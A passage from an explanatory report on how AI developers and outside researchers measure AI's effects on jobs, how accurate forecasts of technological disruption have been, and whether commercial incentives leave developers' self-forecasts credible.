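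Employees used *Clio* (2024), a tool that has Claude read the conversations in place of a person. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such tools, describes the steps. Claude first summarises what the user wanted, leaving out names and other personal details. The software then groups similar summaries into clusters, discards clusters with too few conversations or users, and has a model grade the description of each remaining cluster from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy. To match a conversation to one of O\*NET's tasks, Claude works down a tree from broad categories to narrow ones, because the full list is too long to choose from directly.

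Handa and colleagues counted a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. This threshold protects users but also excludes rare uses, so a task with no recorded use may still appear in some conversations.

"Which Economic Tasks Are Performed with AI?" found that computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2 percent of conversations with Claude. People used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36 percent of occupations, but for three quarters or more in only about 4 percent. In physical therapy, for example, they used it for research and patient education but not for hands-on treatment. People worked with Claude in 57 percent of conversations, for example by revising a draft together, and handed the task over in the other 43 percent. Anthropic's January 2026 report added measures of how much autonomy users give Claude, how often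 it succeeds, and whether the purpose is work, study or personal. It identified more than 3,000 different work tasks, but the ten most common made up 24 percent of conversations.

In July 2026, Google published a comparable study, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), which analysed nearly 15 million interactions with Gemini and Google's AI search from two weeks in April. Software stripped out personal information, summarised each conversation, discarded the original text, and dropped any cluster of conversations with fewer than ten users. People used the tools for tasks in occupations that employ about 88 percent of US workers, but in the median occupation with any use, they used them for only 21 percent of tasks. In non-routine cognitive work, such as testing hypotheses or creative design, fewer than 10 percent of conversations were attempts to automate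 a task from start to finish.

Iscenko and colleagues concluded that their data do not support claims that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a massive scale. The data are a poor test of those claims because they exclude the content of paid traffic through Gemini's API, which lets businesses build the model into their own software. Companies would be most likely to automate a process through the API. At Anthropic, about half of chatbot use looks like automation, compared with about three quarters of API use. The data also cover only two weeks, so they are weak evidence of what is about to happen, and Iscenko and colleagues caution that the results could change as models improve.

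### Observed exposure and the search for job losses

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined the 2023 ratings with the company's usage data. Their measure, observed exposure, counts a task as covered if a language model could in theory speed it up and people use Claude for it often enough at work. They give automated use full weight and assistance half. To score an occupation, they average across its tasks, weighting each by the time it takes.

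Suppose the payroll clerk spends 20 percent of her week answering questions about pay, which employers automate with Claude, and 30 percent checking timesheets, where Claude only assists. Her other tasks barely appear in the data. Assisted work counts half as much as automated work, so her observed exposure is 20 + 15 = 35 percent.

The 2023 ratings put 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations within reach of language models, but Claude covered only 33 percent. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, and data entry workers reached 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no observed exposure. Some of the gap between theory and use comes from law and habit. The ratings treat authorising drug refills as fully exposed, for example, but Massenkoff and McCrory had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Some of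 the gap must also come from counting only Claude, which leaves out work done with rival models.

They then looked for job losses using the kind of comparison McCrory reported in July. They compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to those with none, before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Unemployment rose slightly more among the exposed workers, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, the rate of starting new jobs in exposed occupations was 14 percent lower than in 2022, while older workers showed no such fall. The fall among younger workers was only just statistically significant, and some of them may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school.

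The finding on unemployment rules out a disastrous rise but not a smaller one. The paper estimates that its method could detect a rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group relative to the comparison group. The exposed group is a quarter of a US labour force of roughly 170 million, so a one-point rise would mean more than 400,000 additional unemployed people. The comparison would not detect a rise in unemployment that AI caused equally in every occupation.

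The software also has difficulty matching conversations to jobs. Someone who asks about nutrition may be a dietitian or may just want to lose weight, and the text often does not show which. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with usage data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which Microsoft researchers had analysed in 2025. The correlation between any two of the four sources' task rankings was at most 0.4. More than 15 percent of the ChatGPT conversations fell under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations that employ 2.4 percent of workers. Most people who edit do so as part of another task, such as preparing a legal document.

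Bick and colleagues concluded that measures of occupational exposure based on chat logs, including Massenkoff and McCrory's, are probably inaccurate. Such errors would tend to hide a real effect on employment, because they put some affected workers in the wrong group. Comparing only the most exposed quarter of workers with those who have zero exposure reduces this problem, since few workers in unexposed jobs, such as cooks, will be misclassified as highly exposed.

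### What a count of messages leaves out

OpenAI avoided part of this problem in *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) by studying more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users who had stated their role when they signed up for a business account. The users fell into eight groups, including sales, design and engineering. Software matched each message to a work activity and checked whether that activity traditionally belonged to the sender's occupation.

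Generic work such as writing emails accounted for 61.5 percent of messages. Another 21.8 percent concerned the sender's own occupation, and 16.8 percent concerned somebody else's. Excluding the generic messages raises that last share to 43.5 percent. The share varied by field, and among designers it was three quarters.

Chin and Richmond give the example of a salesperson who used to hand customer data to an analyst and now explores it with ChatGPT. This could mean less work for analysts. The salesperson could also be examining data that nobody would have had time for, or producing a poor analysis that an analyst later has to redo. The message looks the same in all three cases. Chin and Richmond could not observe whether anyone used the answer, how good it was, how much time it saved, or whether a specialist checked it. They did not estimate effects on employment or productivity, and their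 sample does not represent the US workforce.

The study exposes a weakness in the scores described above, all of which rely on a fixed list of tasks for each occupation. If salespeople take over some of the analysts' work, the official lists will become less accurate for both jobs. OpenAI's September follow-up, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), examined which of these borrowed tasks become a regular part of how people use AI.

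### From tasks to unemployment

Economists need a model of the economy to estimate how AI's effects on tasks would change jobs and wages. The most detailed one from a developer is in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in September. *Economic Scenarios* estimates what would happen by 2030 under assumptions of modest, substantial and extreme change.

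The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks, each of which people perform many times. In the model, AI directly affects the tasks of cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62.4 percent of workers. It affects all other workers, such as electricians and cooks, only indirectly.

By 2030, AI can affect 30 percent of all tasks, and businesses use it 40 percent of the time when they could. AI is therefore involved in 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 percent of the work. Where they use it, productivity rises by about 57 percent, or 0.45 on the logarithmic scale that the model uses. To find the gain for the whole economy, Korinek and colleagues multiply by labour's 60 percent share of income, because AI is taking on work that people used to do:

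0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.03, or about 3 percent.

Output rises by more than this because automated work needs computers and other capital, so investors build more of this capital. Gross domestic product (GDP) ends up 8.3 percent higher than it would have been without AI.

Workers get only part of the gain. Capital takes time to build, so while it is scarce its owners earn a higher return. The average wage rises by 2.1 percent, but it would rise by 5.6 percent if investors could supply any amount of capital at the old rate of return.

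In the model, AI fully automates three quarters of the work it is involved in, or 9 percent of all work. One new human task appears for every four that disappear, so people lose a net 6.75 percent of the work they used to do. Employers need fewer cognitive workers, while a richer economy needs more people in other occupations. Wages in cognitive jobs could in principle fall to a level that keeps everyone employed, but they close only half the gap to that level each year, and employers lay off workers they don't want at the current wage.

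In the model, laid-off workers look for new jobs each month. A former office worker who applies for jobs outside cognitive work is much less likely to get one than someone with experience in that work. The model counts her search as 17 percent of an experienced applicant's in normal times and 8 percent under substantial change. Unemployment rises by the number of workers cognitive occupations have let go, minus the number other occupations have taken on.

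The table gives the main assumptions and results from Korinek and colleagues. Wages and GDP are relative to an economy without AI.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | | |
| Tasks that AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | – | about 35% | about 57% | more than 100% |
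| Share of that work fully automated | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Weight of a job search outside one's own group | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | | |
| GDP | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
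| Wage in other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive jobs, change since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, but unemployment in the whole economy is 11.9 percent. Only the economy-wide figure is comparable with Amodei's 2025 warning of 10 to 20 percent, and it reaches that range only in the extreme scenario. The scenarios also differ from the three in Anthropic's June policy framework, where unemployment in the middle case was about 10 percent.

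### How much depends on the assumptions

Some of the results depend heavily on numbers that nobody knows, such as how quickly wages adjust, for which economists have no agreed value. Under extreme change, if cognitive workers' wages adjusted at once, their unemployment rate would be only 2.6 percent, but their wages would be 42.2 percent lower than without AI. If their wages adjusted very slowly, their unemployment rate would be 24 percent and their wages would be slightly higher than without AI. The average wage under extreme change could also be anywhere from 9.2 percent lower to 30.1 percent higher, depending on how readily investors provide more capital.

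These projections also draw on the older measures. Korinek and colleagues based their starting point for 2026, in which AI affects 14 percent of tasks, on observed exposure. For their 2030 scenarios, they chose 20, 30 and 50 percent to span the range of ratings that Eloundou and colleagues first published in 2023. Even the extreme scenario therefore bases AI's abilities in 2030 on judgements about the models of early 2023. Korinek and colleagues allow that AI may eventually be able to do all cognitive work, but not by 2030.

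To compare the public's expectations, they surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation. The median respondent expected AI to reach that level on six of the tasks by 2030 and a displaced worker to search for about eight months, compared with three in normal times. About 30 percent thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suited it.

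Using answers from the 3,259 people who answered all five questions, the model gave a median GDP gain of 8.6 percent and unemployment of 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. The model calculated both figures from the respondents' assumptions. The respondents were not asked to predict unemployment themselves.

The model leaves out recessions, financial crises, political responses and catastrophic risks from AI, and it assumes no rapid progress in robotics. It also assumes that a displaced worker who finds a job in the other group immediately earns the same as everyone else there, so it understates how much workers lose by changing occupation. It doesn't include the fall in spending when people lose their jobs, which causes the damage in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Accounting for most of these omissions would make the projected outcome for workers worse. But Anthropic's *What will our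 economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, reports that some of the economists who reviewed the work doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

Korinek and colleagues write, "The scenarios are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them." No unemployment figure in 2030 could therefore prove the work wrong on its own. People could still test the model. If AI's capabilities and use in 2030 matched the substantial scenario but unemployment was 9 percent, something important would be missing from the model or wrong in it. Anthropic has not said how likely it considers each scenario, though it knows more than most about how quickly its models are improving.

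### What developers can see and outsiders cannot

Developers have the best data on how people use their products, especially now that AI agents carry out long tasks on their own. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues used records from Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding and other work, to measure its use more precisely and sooner than any outside survey could have. Active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

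Developers can also study their own workforces. In June 2026 the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as much AI output per month as in November 2025. That figure counts the fragments of text that the models produced, so it does not measure how much work those employees got done. Because AI companies adopt their own tools early, changes in their hiring could be an early sign of changes at other office employers. Anthropic has published a report on employment inside the company. It also interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, and they described few layoffs but less hiring.

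Outsiders have better evidence about effects on jobs. The Current Population Survey, the household survey behind US unemployment figures, records whether people have work and what they did before. Payroll records show whom companies employ. Massenkoff and McCrory report that Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, using data from the payroll processor ADP, found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 6 to 16 percent, mainly because of slower hiring. Surveys can also track adoption without developers' help. In February 2026 Gallup found that half of US employees used AI at work, up from 21 percent in the second quarter of 2023, according to Tom's Hardware.

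Outsiders have tried to build their own usage data. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) used about 789,000 publicly available conversations and found that only 0.4 percent of occupations showed AI use in three quarters of their tasks, a tenth of Anthropic's early figure. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) collected 3.8 million files from the code-sharing site GitHub in which people had written instructions for AI agents. Both datasets are weak substitutes for the developers' own records because they include only what users happen to make public, and the GitHub files come mostly from technically skilled early adopters.

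Access to those records is uneven. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (October 2026) released data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, and Anthropic also publishes its index data. Google has not released its task-level data, so Bick and colleagues had to leave Gemini out of their comparison. Researchers found the problems with the Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot measures because they had data to check, but they could not check Google's study in the same way, though it made the most reassuring claim about white-collar jobs.

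### Effects other than jobs

Developers measure much less about schooling, skills and public information, although they count what people use AI for outside work. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of ChatGPT use, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*, which reports on a study OpenAI released in September 2025. At Google, Iscenko and colleagues put the non-work share at over 86 percent for conversational products. They matched these conversations to an official survey of how Americans spend their time and found that questions about government services and civic obligations were almost 20 times as common as the time people spend on them would suggest. They also estimated that if AI saved people 30 minutes a week at home, the unpaid time would be worth about $100 billion a year in the United States. They assumed the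 30 minutes and did not measure whether AI saved any time.

Such counts are no better at revealing harm. A million conversations about homework could mean that pupils are getting help they couldn't afford before, or that they have stopped doing the work themselves. To find out which, someone would have to test what pupils can do without AI and compare them with similar pupils who don't use it. Anthropic has a Societal Impacts team that studies how AI affects people individually and collectively, but the company's economic model has no measure of learning, lost skills or the quality of public information.

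## How accurate forecasts of technological disruption have been

Requiring forecasts by law makes little sense if nobody can make them well. Past predictions about technology and work give some idea of how well developers could forecast disruption, but only where someone can check those predictions against what happened.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score. For each event, a scorer takes the probability that the forecaster gave, subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and squares the result. The score is the average over all the forecasts:

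Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher score would have done better by giving that answer every time.

Suppose that two economists, Anna and Ben, forecast four events for the coming year. The numbers are invented.

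| Event | Anna | Ben | Did it happen? | Anna's squared gap | Ben's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment passes 5% | 10% | 60% | No | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Graduate vacancies fall by a tenth | 70% | 90% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Half of large firms use AI agents | 80% | 90% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Average wages fall | 20% | 70% | No | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | | **0.045** | **0.22** |

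Ben's forecasts were better for both events that happened, and he could truthfully say he predicted them. Anna's score is still far better, because Ben was also confident about two events that never happened.

Forecasters also get their best expected score under this formula by reporting the probability they believe. If Anna believes an event has a 30 percent chance and says so, her expected score is 0.21. It rises to a worse 0.25 if she says 10 percent to sound reassuring, and to 0.30 if she says 60 percent to sound alarming.

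Some people forecast measurably better than others, and researchers call those with a record of unusually accurate predictions superforecasters. On one set of questions, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives a score of 0.111 for the superforecasters' median answers and 0.145 for the general public's, where lower is better. Those scores are equivalent to missing by 33 percentage points on every question for the superforecasters and 38 for the public. The paper's AI system did about as well as the superforecasters.

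Amodei's forecast can't be scored with the formula because he said "could" instead of giving a probability. If unemployment never reaches 10 percent, reading "could" as a 5 percent chance would give him an almost perfect score of 0.0025, while reading it as 80 percent would give him 0.64. Anthropic's scenarios can't be scored either, because they don't include probabilities.

### Earlier forecasts of job losses

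In the late 2000s, the economist Alan Blinder estimated that employers could move roughly a quarter of US jobs abroad. Massenkoff and McCrory reviewed his estimate and others in a March 2026 paper for Anthropic, and wrote that most of the jobs he had identified still showed healthy growth a decade later. Many readers wanted to know which jobs would move, but Blinder had estimated only which ones could. An occupation can also grow while losing some work to other countries, if demand for what it produces rises fast enough.

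The best-known estimate for automation dates from 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford put 47 percent of US employment at high risk from computers, perhaps within a decade or two. They were judging what computers might become able to do, and did not estimate how many jobs employers would cut. Thirteen years later, nothing close to half of American jobs has disappeared. Economists still use the work to classify occupations, and Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, call it the standard baseline for that purpose. Its ranking of occupations can be sensible even if the 47 percent figure is a poor guide to how many people will lose their jobs.

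The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes numerical ten-year projections of employment in each occupation. Massenkoff and McCrory report that these have usually had the direction right but have been little more accurate than extending past trends in a straight line. Any developer's forecast should be more accurate than that. Massenkoff and McCrory's own measure, observed exposure, agrees slightly with the Bureau's latest projections. For every 10 points of extra exposure, projected growth to 2034 is 0.6 points lower. This compares one projection with another and doesn't test either against actual employment.

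Even after a change has happened, researchers may not agree on what caused it. Massenkoff and McCrory note that studies of industrial robots reach opposite conclusions about employment, and that economists still disagree about how many jobs trade with China eliminated. Anyone can check a forecast of the unemployment rate against official figures, but economists may disagree for decades about how much of that unemployment AI caused.

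### What AI executives predicted

Four recent statements have dates that allow some kind of check. Axios reported the three from 2025, and Lichtenberg reported McCrory's.

| Statement | Deadline | Position in late 2026 | Can anyone judge it yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, January 2025: "probably in 2025" Meta and others will have an AI that is effectively a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | People routinely give coding agents long tasks | Yes, loosely: about right on ability, but he set no test |
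| Amodei, May 2025: AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | May 2030 | Unemployment is 4.0% | No |
| Amodei, May 2025: companies' use of AI will tip towards automation in "as little as a couple of years or less" | About May 2027 | About three quarters of Claude's API use looks like automation | No, and he set no threshold |
| McCrory, July 2026: unemployment will not be noticeably higher in a year because of AI | July 2027 | Unemployment has fallen from 4.2% in June to 4.0% | No, but it is on course |

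Zuckerberg's deadline is the only one that has passed. The rapid growth in long Codex tasks in the first half of 2026 suggests that his prediction of what AI would be able to do was roughly right, though perhaps a few months early. He also claimed that companies would eventually need fewer people to write code, but he gave no date for that.

The period covered by Amodei's warning about unemployment has more than three years left. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the US rate fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026, although employers shed a net 6,000 jobs and analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. The rate fell because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year. The rate does not count people who have stopped looking for work, so it could miss some who lost jobs to AI and gave up. Even if all of that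 million had kept looking and found no work, unemployment would be only about 4.6 percent.

For unemployment to reach 10 percent by May 2030, about 10 million more people would have to be out of work, an increase of roughly 240,000 a month starting now. That is a large increase but not an impossible one, since the rate doubled from 5 to 10 percent in the recession that began in 2007. Massenkoff and McCrory calculated that if every worker in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their job, unemployment would rise from 4 to 13 percent. Amodei's range therefore implies that nearly all workers in the most exposed occupations would lose their jobs, or that smaller losses would be spread across many more occupations.

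Other executives gave no date and have since changed their minds. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had warned that whole classes of jobs would disappear. In late May 2026 he told a conference in Sydney that the mass loss of white-collar jobs he had expected had not happened and that his intuition about the economy had been wrong, according to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026). Because he had set no deadline, he could equally have said that the losses were still coming. Jim Farley, the head of Ford, had predicted that AI would replace nearly half of US white-collar workers. Ford later hired hundreds of engineers because it still needed experts to check the quality of its automated tools.

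### What has happened to jobs so far

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an updated study of ADP payroll records, provides the strongest evidence that AI may already be affecting some workers. It followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same group of firms. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, compared with about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The study found no evidence of widespread job losses.

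Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed group therefore had about 19 percent fewer jobs than if it had kept pace with the others. The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave 15 percent. As before, the gap came mainly from slower hiring. The losses were also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could draw this distinction only because Anthropic publishes usage data.

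They do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap narrows when they account for the education that different occupations require, it is smaller in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT was released. But it remains when they leave out technology firms, and it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) examined whether the Danish firms that adopt AI are the ones hiring fewer young people. The study linked a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, it could rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent on chatbot users' earnings or hours. Employment of young people in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at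 workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

The Danish evidence counts against blaming AI for the American gap, but it doesn't settle the matter. The records end in December 2024, when people mostly used chatbots rather than agents that carry out long tasks alone. Comparing adopters with other firms also misses any effect that reaches both, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out. If every accounting firm recruited fewer graduates because it expected AI to do their work, firms with and without chatbots would look the same.

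The Danish survey also suggests why fast adoption has changed employment figures so little. Among chatbot users, 85 percent spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Where employers promoted the technology, about 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output.

Employers' own explanations for job cuts make AI's effect look more dramatic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. In the first eleven months of 2026, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21 percent of the total, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). AI's share rose faster than the number of cuts attributed to it because other layoffs fell. Total announced cuts dropped by 41 percent to 692,510, and more than half of that drop came from government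 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been 12 percent.

These figures are a doubtful measure of what AI has done so far. They count announcements, including long-term plans such as Procter & Gamble's to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. They also vary sharply from month to month. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. A few big announcements probably explain that increase better than a sudden change in the technology.

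Employers may also blame AI for layoffs that it didn't cause. Since 2025, New York has asked employers to disclose on official layoff notices whether AI played a part. Giella found that no notices cited AI in the year after the change. Either AI caused very few large layoffs in New York, or employers give different reasons on official notices than they do elsewhere.

Employers' stated reasons for job cuts can also understate AI's effect. A firm that stops recruiting graduates announces no job cuts, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that most of the change was in hiring. But even if AI caused every cut that employers attributed to it in 2026, the total would be less than 0.1% of the US labour force.

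### Developers, economists and trained forecasters

Most specialists expect much less disruption than Amodei warned of. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public (counts from Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. They also expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have or want a job, to fall slightly, by about as much as an ageing population would cause anyway. Employees of AI companies expected the same, so Amodei's figures do not seem to reflect a consensus in his industry.

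Karger and colleagues also used scenarios to collect forecasts that can be scored for accuracy. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked respondents how likely each was and what the economy would look like in each case. On average, economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, yet the economists expected labor force participation to fall only from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI.

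Disagreement was larger within each group than between groups. Experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. This supports Cochrane's doubts about developers' ability to forecast employment, since even a perfectly candid account of the next model would not settle the disagreement about economic effects.

Nobody can yet say which group forecasts the economy best, since their forecasts are for 2030 and 2050. Earlier forecasts of what AI can do can now be checked, and outsiders have tended to be too cautious. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on long-term risks with 169 participants. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were equally accurate overall.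 But both groups underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and superforecasters underestimated it more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

A later panel of experts made the same mistake. Its median member expected the best model to score 14 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the same panel expected much slower progress than AI company leaders who warn of imminent superintelligence. Given the panel's record on forecasting capability, its disagreement with the leaders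 is poor evidence that they are wrong.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that participants in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated progress on AI tests but slightly overestimated economic indicators, although the economic error was small enough to be chance. Altman and Farley made a much larger error in the same direction. People who see a model improve quickly may assume that employers will change just as quickly.

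Developers could reasonably forecast, six to twelve months ahead, how their next model will perform on a named test, how many businesses will use it, and for which tasks. They would often be wrong, as the experts were about programming, but they have the relevant data and would soon learn of their errors. A developer that made 20 such forecasts every six months would have 100 scored results after two and a half years. A forecast of unemployment in 2030 produces only one result, and by then the developer will have released many more models.

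Economy-wide forecasts also depend on things that no developer knows, such as how quickly wages will adjust. Neither developers nor the economists who might check their work have a record of accurate forecasts several years ahead. A law could still require developers to publish a figure, but readers would have no grounds for trusting it more than a linear extrapolation of past trends.

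## Whether commercial incentives leave developers' forecasts credible

A developer that could forecast well might still publish a forecast it doesn't believe. Cochrane suspected AI companies of exaggerating the power of their models to attract investors, while other critics suspect them of hiding harm. Both suspicions are reasonable, because developers speak to investors, customers, recruits, officials, courts and voters, and a prediction that pleases one audience can seriously hurt the company with another.

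### What each audience rewards

A forecast of mass job loss can show investors how much AI could earn. If software could do the work of a million clerks who each earn $60,000 a year (an illustrative figure), employers would be spending $60 billion a year on work that a developer could sell for less. A developer that captured a tenth of that sum would have $6 billion in annual revenue. The same forecast could impress employers choosing a supplier, because they stand to save on wages.

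Even warnings of catastrophe can help a company sell shares. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it offers shares to the public, presented the offering as a step toward reducing the dangers of AI. Securities law also encourages companies to list many risks, because shareholders who lose money can sue over a risk the company left out. Anthropic's list took up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages. But a prospectus does not have to give probabilities, so readers cannot tell which of these risks the company expects to occur.

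Some recruits are drawn to companies that voice concern about AI. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) said that Anthropic's support for regulation might help it hire researchers who put safety first. Semafor later reported that most of the company's fights with the White House had improved its reputation among the engineers it wanted to hire. Neither report gave hiring figures, and the concern that attracts these recruits is mostly about safety, not jobs.

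Government policy can give a developer reasons to overstate or understate the disruption it expects. A large company may gain from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, which gives it a reason to sound alarmed. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing such "regulatory capture" in October 2025. But Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) pointed out that a company that falls out with the administration can lose federal contracts and influence over policy. Within a week of the accusation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a post stressing that the company had government contracts and agreed with President Trump on AI policy.

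A year later, Anthropic told investors that its safety stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). It also indicated that it did not plan to change its behaviour, according to an Axios report quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026).

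Any developer with federal customers has reason to avoid annoying officials, because the government has shown that it can damage a company it is in dispute with. In February 2026 Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the Department of War then labelled the company a national security risk, a district court found the government's actions retaliatory, and a divided appeals panel later upheld the label. The dispute was about military uses, so it does not show that forecasts provoke retaliation.

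Voters and workers mostly reward developers for reassuring them. Gizmodo noted that politicians in both parties increasingly campaign against AI, and that Anthropic reportedly planned to list public hostility as a key risk for investors.

Commercial pressure encourages developers to exaggerate distant upheaval across the whole industry and to understate imminent harm that can be traced to their own company. Predicting that AI in general will transform work at some point in the next several years impresses investors without committing the developer to anything. It is much riskier commercially for a developer to predict that its own product will eliminate 40,000 bookkeeping jobs next year. A legal duty to publish self-forecasts would require more predictions of this riskier kind.

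### When silence counts as a confession

Pressure to understate harm matters less when a company can prove what it says, for example by giving outsiders the data. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed companies that can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it. They showed that such a company may publish even bad results, because people will assume the worst if it stays silent.

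Imagine six developers that have each studied how many jobs their products eliminate in a year. They found 0, 20,000, 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 and 100,000. The public knows these figures but not which developer found which, and every developer wants to look as harmless as possible. If all six stay silent, the public assumes the average, 50,000, for each of them. The three developers with lower figures would look less harmful if they published, so they do. The average for those still silent is now 80,000, so the developer that found 60,000 publishes too. That leaves two with an average of 90,000, and the one that found 80,000 publishes. The public can then infer that the last developer found 100,000, so that developer gains nothing by staying silent.

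Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that this process can stop early if outsiders don't know whether a company has any evidence. Add six developers that have done no study and whose products eliminate 50,000 jobs each on average. They have nothing to publish, and they cannot prove that they have nothing. The developers that found 80,000 and 100,000 can now hide among them. The average for the eight silent companies is

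(6 × 50,000 + 80,000 + 100,000) ÷ 8 = 60,000.

The two most harmful developers look better than they are, and the six that did no research look worse. The developer that found exactly 60,000 has nothing to gain or lose by publishing.

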